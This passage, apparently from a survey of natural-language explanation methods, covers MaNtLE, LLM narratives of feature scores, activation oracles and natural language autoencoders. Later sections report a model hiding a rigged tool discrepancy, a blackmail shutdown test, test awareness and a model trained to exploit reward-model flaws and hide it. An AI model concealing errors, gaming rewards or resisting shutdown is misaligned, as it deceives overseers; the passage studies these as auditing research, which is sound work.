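| MaNtLE, best of 20 | 69.5% | 55.1% |
| MaNtLE, best across columns | 72.2% | 55.4% |

Menon and colleagues report that MaNtLE's explanations are 11% more faithful than those of Anchors and 37% more faithful than LIME's. These are relative gains, and the absolute gains are about 7 and 19 percentage points. No method in the comparison could query the classifier more than 15 times. They chose this limit because queries to a large model can be expensive, but LIME typically uses 5,000 altered copies of an input from a table, and here it had only one per input.

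The lead over Anchors depends on how MaNtLE selects its sentence. It keeps the candidate that best matches the classifier's predictions on the ten inputs, and the test then scores that candidate on the same ten. If five useless rules each matched any given prediction half the time by luck, the best of the five would still match 6.8 of the ten on average. Without the selection, MaNtLE scores 55.6%, well below Anchors. On new inputs, which are the fairer test, Anchors leads by five points.

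MaNtLE does much better when a short rule exists. A version trained only on tasks whose rules contain AND or OR reached 93.7% agreement on unseen tasks of the same kind. Real classifiers often don't follow a single short rule, and when one does, ten rows may not reveal it. Synthetic tasks provide plenty of the known answers that calibration requires, but success on them is a poor predictor of success on a real neural network.

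Two other tests are more encouraging. Menon and colleagues checked whether words such as "seldom" and "certainly" matched how often a rule held on other examples, and found a strong correlation of 0.78. They also gave MaNtLE's rules and human-written ones to a program that labels data by following instructions. In spotting forged banknotes, the program was 52.4% accurate with MaNtLE's rules and 56.4% with human rules. In spotting liver patients, it was 51.4% accurate with MaNtLE's rules and 48.6% with human rules. The two kinds of rule were about equally useful, but neither helped much, since random guessing between two labels would be right about half the time.

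### The user study

Twenty-three online workers predicted an income classifier's outputs before and after reading explanations. This time LIME and Anchors could make their full number of queries. Workers' predictions improved in 46% of cases and got worse in 19% after they read MaNtLE's explanations. With LIME, predictions improved in 15% and got worse in 38%, and with Anchors they improved in 19% and got worse in 31%.

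The accuracies behind these figures are less impressive:

| Explanation | Edited inputs, before and after | New inputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 71.5%, 67.7% | 60.0%, 56.9% |
| Anchors | 63.1%, 55.4% | 67.7%, 63.8% |
| MaNtLE | 53.8%, 60.8% | 66.1%, 67.7% |

Accuracy rose only with MaNtLE's explanations. On edited inputs, however, the workers who saw them started almost 18 points below those who saw LIME's, so they had more room to improve, and they still finished behind. Menon and colleagues warn that comparing raw accuracies can mislead because workers started at different levels. With so few workers, those differences also make the improvements hard to interpret.

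Menon and colleagues also restricted the study to rules that MaNtLE generated with at least 85% confidence. After people in a pilot struggled with words such as "seldom", the researchers replaced these words with percentages, as in "95% of the time".

In a separate survey, 25 people rated the explanations from 1 to 5. For overall preference, MaNtLE scored 3.44, Anchors 3.28 and LIME 2.16. Some found MaNtLE's sentences clear but not descriptive enough.

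### Where the rules fall short

MaNtLE works only on tables, and its input has room for 10 to 12 rows. Menon and colleagues think it may never combine three or more conditions, in which case it could not state the rule about country, marriage and working hours that Anchors found. It also handles numbers badly. One of its rules for banknotes was "If kurtosis lesser than 9600, then it is frequently Fake", where kurtosis is a measurement taken from an image of the note. Another rule put the dividing line at 0.995, so every banknote probably falls below 9,600.

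A rule can match all of a classifier's predictions without describing how the classifier works. Suppose someone turned the 1,000 invented X-rays into a table with one column for haze and one for the tag. "If haze, then pneumonia" and "if tag, then pneumonia" would both match every prediction of both classifiers, so the explainer could print either rule for either classifier. Rudin's term "summaries of predictions" therefore fits MaNtLE's sentences well.

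### Putting measurements into words

Other systems measure something about the classifier first and use a language model only to describe the measurements. In *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei start with an importance score for each feature, computed by LIME or one of three similar methods. In one example, a classifier labels a wine "high quality". Volatile acidity has a score of 0.10, which supports the label, and residual sugar has −0.04, which counts against it. A language model, either T5 or BART, then turns the scores into a paragraph.

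For the training texts, eight computer science experts wrote 700 descriptions of charts showing such scores. Only 469 passed a manual check, so even experts found the task difficult. Unlike the people who described birds or X-rays, they were describing a measurement of the classifier, so the training rewards text that reports the scores correctly. Burton and colleagues also replaced feature names with codes such as "F4" during training, much as MaNtLE's tasks use random letters.

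LIME or another method can make errors when it computes the scores, and comparing the text with the scores would not reveal them. The language model can also make errors when it writes. Burton and colleagues read the descriptions that eight versions of BART wrote for 30 test cases, and found that between 25% and 42% of the sentences contained a mistake or made no sense. Error rates were 3–22% for sentences naming the most important features, but 49–91% for sentences with phrases such as "among these" or "all the remaining features". In one description, BART listed three top features and then wrote that "among these" only marital status had a negative effect, although marital status was not one of the three.

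Large language models write more fluently, but they sometimes replace a surprising measurement with a plausible one. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) tested this with SHAP, which scores how far each feature raised or lowered a prediction. They reversed the signs in the tables, so that scoring more goals appeared to lower a football team's chance of having the man of the match. The models should have reported the reversed signs, but they described 15% to 31% of the features with the original sign, when ordinary mistakes would account for about 4%. Here the changes restored the correct signs, but the same tendency would hide a classifier's behaviour when it really is strange.

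Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, found the habit with unaltered tables too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the direction of a feature's influence correctly in 98.6% of cases, but two small models did so in only 71.2% and 76.2%. In one dataset about promotions, one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o-mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, presumably because people expect more experience to be better. More women than men were in that range, so the model described the most important feature correctly for 37% of the women and 70% of the men.

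Programs can catch many of these errors because the table gives the right answer. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had GPT-4o extract what each text claimed about each feature, then compared the claims with the table. This flagged all 60 texts written from scrambled tables and only one of 53 correct texts, but it doesn't test whether the scores in the table are themselves correct. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that uses the same kind of check to produce corrections.

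The image pipeline that Wojciechowski and colleagues built in 2024 has more steps where errors can enter. It traces the prediction's score back through the layers to measure each unit's influence on the decision, but this could pick the wrong units. Another model writes a phrase for each unit based on the images that activate it most strongly, and the phrase could misdescribe the unit. GPT-4 then turns the list of phrases into an explanation, and could distort the list.

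When people compared GPT-4's explanations with the lists, they found added information in 8% and important omissions in 44%. When Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4, 46% contained additions. Wojciechowski and colleagues expected omissions because they had asked for a readable summary. Additions can be subtle. One explanation for the label "volcano" mentions a gusher of water "which could be interpreted as lava". The gusher comes from the description of a unit, but GPT-4 seems to have added the comparison with lava to explain it.

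Some of the omissions are deliberate, because GPT-4 is instructed to leave out features that do not fit the label, such as "animal heads" for "dentist", and never to mention having done so. This makes the explanations more plausible. But an engineer would do better to read the list of units, because if the classifier did rely on something unrelated to dentistry, the explanation would omit it, and the engineer needs to know about it.

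## Explainers trained on measurements of a language model's internals

A language model is also a classifier. At each step it scores every token in a fixed vocabulary and picks one, much as the bird classifier scores 200 species. This is easiest to see when a multiple-choice question limits the answer to the letters A, B, C and D.

MaNtLE learned from rules generated by a program, so its training involved no real classifier. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead took their explanation labels from the model being explained. They ran experiments on a language model, turned each result into a sentence and trained an explainer to produce that sentence, so nobody had to write down why the model had given an answer.

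### Turning an experiment into a label

One set of experiments used exam questions with four possible answers. Li and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The answer is B" to each question, choosing the letter at random, and recorded the model's answer with and without the hint. If the model answers B with the hint and D without it, a program writes the label "The most likely output would change to Answer: D". If the model answers D both times, the label says that the output would remain unchanged. The explainer receives the question and the hint, and has to predict how removing the hint would affect the model's answer.

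The loss is the usual penalty for departing from a reference sentence:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(T(\mathcal{M},q)\mid q\big)\big].$$

Here *q* is the question put to the explainer *ℰ*, and *T*(*ℳ*, *q*) is the label that the experiment *T* produces for the explained model *ℳ*.

The formula is familiar, but taking the labels from measurements fixes a fault in training on human reasons. In the invented hospital, training on radiologists' sentences discouraged the explainer from mentioning the tag that classifier B relied on. If the labels came from erasing the tag and recording B's new output, training would penalize the explainer more for denying that the tag mattered. Classifiers A and B would also produce different labels.

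Li and colleagues also ran experiments inside the network, using activation patching. The model reads "Paris is the capital of" and a short list of countries to choose from. The researchers replace some of its activations with those it computes for "Rome is the capital of". If the answer changes from France to Italy, the replaced activations affected it. The label again records whether the answer changed, and to what.

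Other labels describe features, which are directions in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder had split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into about 131,000 features per layer, and a public database called Neuronpedia had machine-written descriptions of them. A description is good if another model, the simulator, can use it to predict where the feature is active. The best description of a direction *v* is therefore

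$$\arg\max_E\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{corr}_t\big(a_v(x,t),\,\hat a(x,t,E)\big)\big],$$

where *a<sub>v</sub>* is the feature's actual activation at token *t* of a text *x*, and *â* is the simulator's prediction from description *E*. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the description "city names" would score well.

Li and colleagues insert the feature or activation into the explainer's prompt in place of the list of numbers that normally represents a token. The prompt then reads "At layer 12, [activation] encodes" and the explainer continues the sentence. If the explainer and the model it explains use lists of different lengths, a matrix trained along with the explainer converts the model's list to the explainer's length. The explainers for hints received only text.

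### Accuracy against other explainers

For each explained model, Li and colleagues compared a trained copy of that model with a different trained model and with an untrained copy. The table gives the share of predictions that were right both about whether the answer would change and about what it would be. (For hints, "Llama" is the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for chat.)

| Explained model | Explainer | Patching | Hints |
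|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Trained copy | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained copy | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama | Trained copy | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama | Trained Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| Llama | Untrained copy | 3.2% | 8.1% |

For hints, 12,642 training examples per explained model were enough. Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer in about two thirds of the test questions, but without training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

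For feature descriptions, a language model judged how closely each description matched the one in the database. A trained copy of Llama scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 58.5 for reusing the description of the most similar training feature and 40.1 for Llama without the training. After training on 1,024 features per layer, or about 32,000 in total, the copy reached 71% to 89% of its final score, depending on the measure. Qwen, whose final scores were lower, reached 24% to 66% of them with the same number of features.

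### When a model explains itself best

Li and colleagues' main claim, which they call the privileged access hypothesis, is that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. The table supports this, but the advantage may not come from introspection.

The explainers for hints had no activations to read. A trained copy of Qwen starts with Qwen's weights, so it can work out Qwen's answer much as Qwen would. Llama has to predict a different model's answers, and its prompt doesn't include the answer Qwen gave with the hint. Including that answer would probably have narrowed the gap. In the prompt-editing experiments, the two models predicted each other as well as themselves. There, Karvonen and colleagues showed the predictor the explained model's full response and asked only whether an edit would change the behaviour.

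Patching does involve activations, so Li and colleagues tried leaving them out of the prompt. The copy of Qwen still got 59.9% of its predictions right, more than Llama did with the activations. For both explained models, slightly over half of the copy's lead over the other model remained.

For feature descriptions, an explainer's similarity to the explained model mattered more than whether the two were identical. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B, an earlier release and the chat version, scored 77.0 and 77.1, at least as well as the copy. When Gemma-2-9B was the explained model, its chat version scored 57.1 and its own copy only 43.5. Llama-3.1-70B, though much larger than the model it was explaining, scored 63.9. Its score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained the conversion matrix to match the two models' activations. On whole activations instead of single features, the same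 training raised its score from 12.6 to 33.8, still well below the copy's 49.7. An outside explainer's main difficulty seems to be reading activations in an unfamiliar format, which training can only partly remove.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly concludes that a model's advantage over other models in explaining its own internals isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. The paper attributes the advantage to architecture, because a model computes in its own representational space, while another model first has to translate.

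Li and colleagues train only the copy and leave the explained model unchanged, because they think it is more useful to explain existing models. Their results are a practical reason to build the explainer from the model it explains. They don't answer the objection to a second black box, because the copy is still a second model and nobody can read its weights either.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, come closer to doing without a second model. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain its own behaviour and then tested the explanations against that same trained model. The labels came from experiments before training, and training changes behaviour, so some of the labels became out of date. A model that used to follow a hint, for instance, might now ignore it. To limit such changes, the researchers added a penalty:

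$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> gives the original model's probabilities for its answers *y*, *p* gives the current model's, and KL is the divergence that Kim and colleagues used to align attention maps.

On test questions where the old and new behaviours called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments of people's conduct, and 63% for refusals of requests. If the model had imitated the labels, its explanations would have fit the old behaviour better, as they did without the penalty.

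Guo and colleagues also patched activations at many points in the network. The effects on the answer and on the explanation correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the explanation draws on some of the computation behind the answer, as an introspective explanation should. But these explanations describe a model that explanation training has altered, so anyone auditing the original would still need to know how much the two models differ.

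### Questions with answers in the source text

Other researchers train explainers to answer any question about an activation. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) sets out this task and trains an explainer, which it calls a decoder, on activations paired with questions and answers. For each example, a language model writes an instruction, such as "act like a pirate", and questions about it. The explained model processes a conversation under that instruction, and the explainer receives some of the resulting activations and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The answer follows from the instruction, so no experiment is needed to establish it, but the activations may not contain it.

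The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists as one of the method's challenges that the learned mapping from activations to text may not generalise. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to make the mapping more general by adding other training tasks. Some were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In most of the roughly one million examples, the explainer had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. Any text can supply such examples, because the missing tokens are the answer.

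Instead of replacing a token's numbers, they added the activation *v* to the explainer's own activation *h* after an early layer:

$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

This scales *v* to the same length as *h*, so activations from different layers have a similar influence.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested these explainers, which they call activation oracles, on information that was in the model but not in its input. Other researchers had trained 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. For the open models, it correctly answered questions such as what the person's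 favourite food was about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained explainer. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered correctly 35% of the time.

These scores are low, but an explainer that only recovered the surrounding text could not have achieved them. Karvonen and colleagues accept much of the objection that explainers add a second black box. They describe their method as "black-box interpretability", because it produces answers without showing how it reached them, and they report that it often guesses when its confidence is low.

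### Vague and invented answers

Tests on ordinary models went worse. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes tests in which an oracle was asked what a model was uncertain about as it worked through problems. Another model classed 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic, for example that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Some of the specific answers were made up. During a problem about melting ice cubes, the oracle answered that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid. Before the model answered each of four arithmetic problems, the oracle predicted "the number 10". The correct answers were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138.

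An oracle can also be right merely by recovering nearby words from the activations, which Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion, or by answering from its own knowledge. On subjects that Chinese models censor, it did as well or better without activations. To rule out text inversion, the researchers gave a model either a complete problem or one with information missing, then had it process the same neutral phrase in both cases. The oracle received activations from that phrase alone and had to judge whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases.

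In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) partly blame the labels. They argue that the activations often don't contain the answers to the questions in Pan and colleagues' data, so training on that data rewards guessing. To make new examples, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The text of the first part was not supposed to reveal the answer, but its activations might contain it. On a new set of tests where guessing scores about 0, the new examples raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310, and further changes raised it to 0.435. They still call the gains in capability marginal and report frequent hallucinations.

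They also defend the older oracles on one point. When asked whether a model was telling a user what the user wanted to hear, an oracle answered "No" by default and was right only half the time. The probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" were much more informative, with an AUC of 0.83. The default to "No" probably doesn't explain all of the earlier failure, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUCs on their version of the task, and none was above 0.60.

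Asking the same question several times can filter out many wrong answers. On the secret words, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers given in at least eight of ten attempts, 94.3% were right, but fewer than a fifth of the questions still had an answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate confidence on the same kind of task and found that agreement among twenty attempts was the best calibrated for free-text answers. Agreement can't expose a mistake that the explainer makes every time, such as always answering "10".

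Activation oracles were among the tools that failed to help an observer predict the effects of prompt edits. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs changed the observer's predictions, but the improvements were offset by cases where the output was misleading or left out what mattered. They had Claude Fable 5 adjust the prompts and settings overnight, but this did not help. The same kinds of tool had helped uncover behaviour that researchers had trained into models. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that such training may shift a model's activations in a way that is unusually easy to detect.

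What an oracle detects also depends on the model it is built from. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained small models with odd habits, such as a preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines, and built oracles from them. The oracle built from an Italian-food model rarely detected that preference in related models, but it detected the submarine fixation about as well as an oracle built from an ordinary model did. The reverse was true of the submarine oracle. They tentatively suggest that a trace of the habit was present in the activations of every training example but no answer ever referred to it, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

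This is the strongest reason in these studies to keep the explainer separate. A copy of the model reads its activations more easily, but it may fail to detect whatever has always been in them. The habits were at full strength, which Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge is the worst case.

### Errors in the measurements

Labels computed from a model can be wrong because the procedure that computed them makes mistakes. Li and colleagues read 100 of the explainer's feature descriptions that their judge had scored zero. They blamed about 44% of these scores on poor labels, 11% on the judge, 18% on features so rarely active that they are hard to describe, and only about 27% on ordinary errors by the explainer. For example, one feature is active on phrases such as "rather than". Its label in the database was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", while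 the explainer's description correctly referred to comparisons and contrasts.

An explainer can be better than its labels because errors that point in different directions partly cancel over many examples. By the simulator's measure, the copy's descriptions scored 45.1 and the database's 43.3. The explainer still learns any error that the labeling procedure makes every time.

Removing part of an input can produce errors of that kind. If a film has both haze and a tag, erasing the tag doesn't change the output of the imagined classifier C, so the label would be "unchanged". An explainer could reproduce that label perfectly without ever revealing that C responds to tags. Feature descriptions have a different limit, because the simulator checks when a feature is active, not what the network does with it.

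Even a correct record may cover less than the reader wants to know. "The answer would change to D" identifies the hint as a cause but doesn't explain why the model followed it. When no hint has been planted, someone has to suspect a cause before any procedure can test it. Li and colleagues regard their explainers as a fast complement to such experiments, and write that in high-stakes cases people must always check the explanations with more rigorous methods.

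No experiment gives a complete description of what an activation contains, so an explainer meant to write one has no measured labels to learn from. Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for labels by rewarding the explainer when another network can rebuild the activation from its description.

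## Natural language autoencoders: explanations without labels

An autoencoder is a network trained to convert its input into a restricted form and then rebuild the input from that form. In a sparse autoencoder, the restricted form is a list of active features, which someone still has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a few short paragraphs of English instead. If a second network can rebuild an activation from the description alone, the description must contain much of the activation's information.

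### From an activation to text and back

The system consists of two modified copies of the explained model, while the original stays frozen. The first copy is the explainer, or "activation verbalizer". Its prompt is a fixed request for a description, with one activation inserted in place of a special token. It responds with four or five short passages. It does not receive the text that the explained model was processing.

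The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description. The researchers cut it off at the layer the original activation came from, so its final activation has the same format. But the reconstructor produces that activation after reading a description, not the original text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the two kinds of activation lie in different regions of the same space. A learned matrix and offset move one region onto the other.

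Write *h* for the original activation, *z* for the description, *E* for the explainer and *R* for the reconstructor. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim E(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\big].$$

The researchers scale both activations to length 1, so the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between them. A cosine of 0.6 gives an error of 0.8, and a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.2. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the original activation's length doesn't affect the error.

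Both networks learn from this error at the same time. The reconstructor can use ordinary supervised learning, because the right answer for each description is the activation it came from. The explainer has to pick words, so it needs reinforcement learning, as the bird explainer did for its sentence reward. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

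Nobody supplies a correct description at this stage, and nothing in the loss asks for text that is readable or true.

In an earlier stage, the researchers trained both networks on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, because an untrained copy of a language model has never received an activation from its own later layers as input and responds with nonsense. Opus read passages that broke off at a random point and listed what a language model would probably be using to predict the next words. One passage on Korean history broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", and the summary included the need to complete the name "Joseon".

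These summaries are a kind of explanation label, written by a model that had the text but not the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt to Opus "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The main training uses no labels, but the explainer begins it already trained on these summaries, and it kept their style of short paragraphs with bold headings throughout.

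To measure progress, the researchers compare the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the system gets 0.15, it has explained 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 70%, of the variance. The summaries alone typically got the system to 30–40%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

### Could the text be a code?

An explainer and a reconstructor that are trained together can end up using words with meanings other than their ordinary ones. In the invented hospital, classifier B's activations record only whether an X-ray has a tag in the corner. Suppose the explainer wrote "haze in the lung" for every tagged film and "clear lungs" for every other. The reconstructor would learn to turn "haze" into the activations for a tag, and the loss would be as low as if the explainer had written "tag", so training on that loss would not favor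 the true word.

Any such preference has to come from the usual meanings of words, which both networks start with. A penalty for changing the explainer's word probabilities too much also helps keep the text readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction was improving.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting the descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor, which would destroy any secret information carried by the exact wording or order. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French all made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the gap did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences hurt reconstruction more, but those changes also remove ordinary information.

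This is good evidence against a code in the wording. However, a model that consistently mislabelled something as "haze" would pass the same tests, because a paraphrase or French translation would preserve the word's meaning. The researchers also expect enough training to produce a code eventually. They haven't seen this happen, though the quality of the writing did decline steadily.

An explainer could also achieve a low loss by copying the text the model was reading, since a reconstructor with the same text could compute the same activation. Some descriptions quote whole sentences. But descriptions are limited to about 500 tokens, and the researchers train on activations from longer texts, so the explainer cannot copy the whole text.

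### What more training adds

The researchers built five tests in which they knew something that an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation gave clues to it. They ran the tests at several points while training explainers for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Scores rose for all three models, although some gains were small, such as the Opus explainer's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The Opus explainer did best on four of the five tests but had the worst reconstruction throughout, so the reconstruction score is a poor guide for comparing explainers of different models.

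The researchers acknowledge that a language model with the full text would do well on all five tests. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model can't report from the text. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text.

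That makes the descriptions useful, but some of the information in them may come from the explainer rather than from Qwen. If an activation encodes that the prose is old-fashioned, the explainer could infer a century from it even if Qwen had never computed one.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make the descriptions worse for auditing. All their scores rose in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less likely to reveal a book's period or the technique behind an answer to a mathematics problem, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the explainer has limited room and drops details that contribute little to the reconstruction.

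Scores on the test closest to explaining a decision hardly improved after the first 100 training steps. In this test, Qwen answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, then one in which it marked a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge model had to tell from the description whether the square had caused the error. The researchers knew the answer because they had also run the question without the misleading mark. An improved design didn't raise the score either. Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, and they note that such tools have failed to predict the effects of prompt edits. If that is right, even a perfect description of an activation would often leave out why the model chose its answer.

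### Confabulation

When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, the explainer's descriptions quoted a line about painting in a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such line. This is confabulation, a fluent but false statement about the model or its input.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured false claims by running the Opus explainer on ordinary text. They used Haiku 4.5 to pick out every claim that could be checked against the text, then judge whether it was true and how specific it was. They report a substantial rate of false claims, which stays roughly flat over training. They had some reason to expect the rate to fall, because deleting a true claim from a description hurts reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

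The explainer's claims about themes were right more often than its claims about names or quotations. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, it named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Deleting a false claim hurt reconstruction more when the claim was related to the text. A likely reason is that the reconstructor can use the wrong chronicle as a sign that the subject is Korean history, so the loss partly rewards a false detail if it suggests the right theme.

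The researchers compared the description of a text's last token with those of the tokens just before it, and found that repeated claims were more likely to be true. They advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and being sceptical of any single statement.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce confabulation directly. For the last 50 training steps, they had a judge model reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. Claims became substantially more accurate, and the only notable downside was that the explainer became worse at reporting concepts they had inserted into the activations. When they used the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is hard to prove false.

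All these measurements concern claims about the text, which a reader can check anyway. Auditors want claims about the model, such as that it planned a rhyme or suspected it was being tested. Nobody knows how often those claims are false, and an explainer that has become more accurate about Korean history may not have become more accurate about the model.

### The answer Opus had already computed

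Anthropic used the explainer when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, a user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that earlier answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

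The researchers checked the account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus was still processing the problem. When Opus wrote its answer, it drew on both the tool's output and, more strongly, its earlier result. This supports the account of the calculation using a method that doesn't involve the explainer, but it doesn't confirm the references to deception.

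In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model switched to it, and in one transcript they included "Russian" before the user had mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses untranslated, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. A question-answering tool would have helped only if someone had thought to ask about the user's native language.

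Another way to test a description is to edit it. Before Opus wrote the second line of the carrot couplet, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", changed the related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation, and about half the time this changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house". The edit might have worked merely by making the word "mouse" more likely, so in a second experiment they made an edit that didn't name the output. Opus had a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, and it gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common.

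These edits show that the text corresponds to something that affects the model's behaviour. But the evidence has gaps. Replacing the activation outright with the edited one left the couplet unchanged, and the number experiment doesn't seem to work on the public version of Opus.

A description can also be right about what information an activation contains even if the model makes little use of that information. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found features in the small language model GPT-2 that responded strongly to particular names. With fifteen of them switched off at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of the test sentences. Munigety argues that, likewise, a description mentioning a concept doesn't show that the rest of the network uses it.

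### Suspected tests and a hidden motive

The most prominent use of these explainers is to find out whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. In one safety test, Opus learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. In one run it chose not to. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

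There are no ground-truth labels for whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect its suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They compared tests with real use, pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction linked to being tested, and rewrote test prompts to sound more natural. The descriptions mostly shifted as expected, although several of the differences from rewriting were within the noise.

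According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of the problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The 26% is useful only for comparison, because the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any one description mentioned a test. Sampling more tokens could only have raised the figure. On the blackmail test, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model openly expressed it.

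The researchers tested the method on a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive, so the correct answer was known. The model exploited supposed flaws in the system that scores AI responses, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and concealed that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the motive without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other tools for reading the model's internals.

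That is a real gain, but the explainer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already absorbed the invented research paper that taught the model about the flaws and could have mentioned them from memory. However, explainers trained on a later layer didn't mention the scoring system, which suggests that the activation made a difference. Whether the explainer drew on memory or the activation hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it does matter to anyone who reads the text as a description of that activation.

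### Examples that anyone can run

In November 2026, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, proposed an explainer that writes examples instead of descriptions. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM. It receives a direction in the explained model's activations and writes a text that should make the model's activations point that way. For a direction *v* and a text *x*, the score is

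$$s(v,x)=\max_{t}\ \cos\big(v,h_t(x)\big),$$

where *h<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) is the explained model's activation at token *t*. The explainer first learns from pairs of directions and texts, which a program collects by running the model on web pages. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for high scores.

The reward comes from the frozen model, so the explainer can't develop a code with another model during training. In a similar system for X-rays, a film with haze and no tag would receive no reward for classifier B's tag direction. Anyone can also repeat the check by running the model on the example, but a sentence such as "the model suspects a test" can't be checked this way.

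The reader then has to work out what the examples have in common. One passage described letters that stopped coming after a telegram, without mentioning war. The MAEM was given the model's activation at the end of that passage and wrote about a woman who "didn't speak of the war" and kept a man's coat in the closet. The check shows that the model treats the two texts alike, but not whether it does so because of the war, the grief or the household objects.

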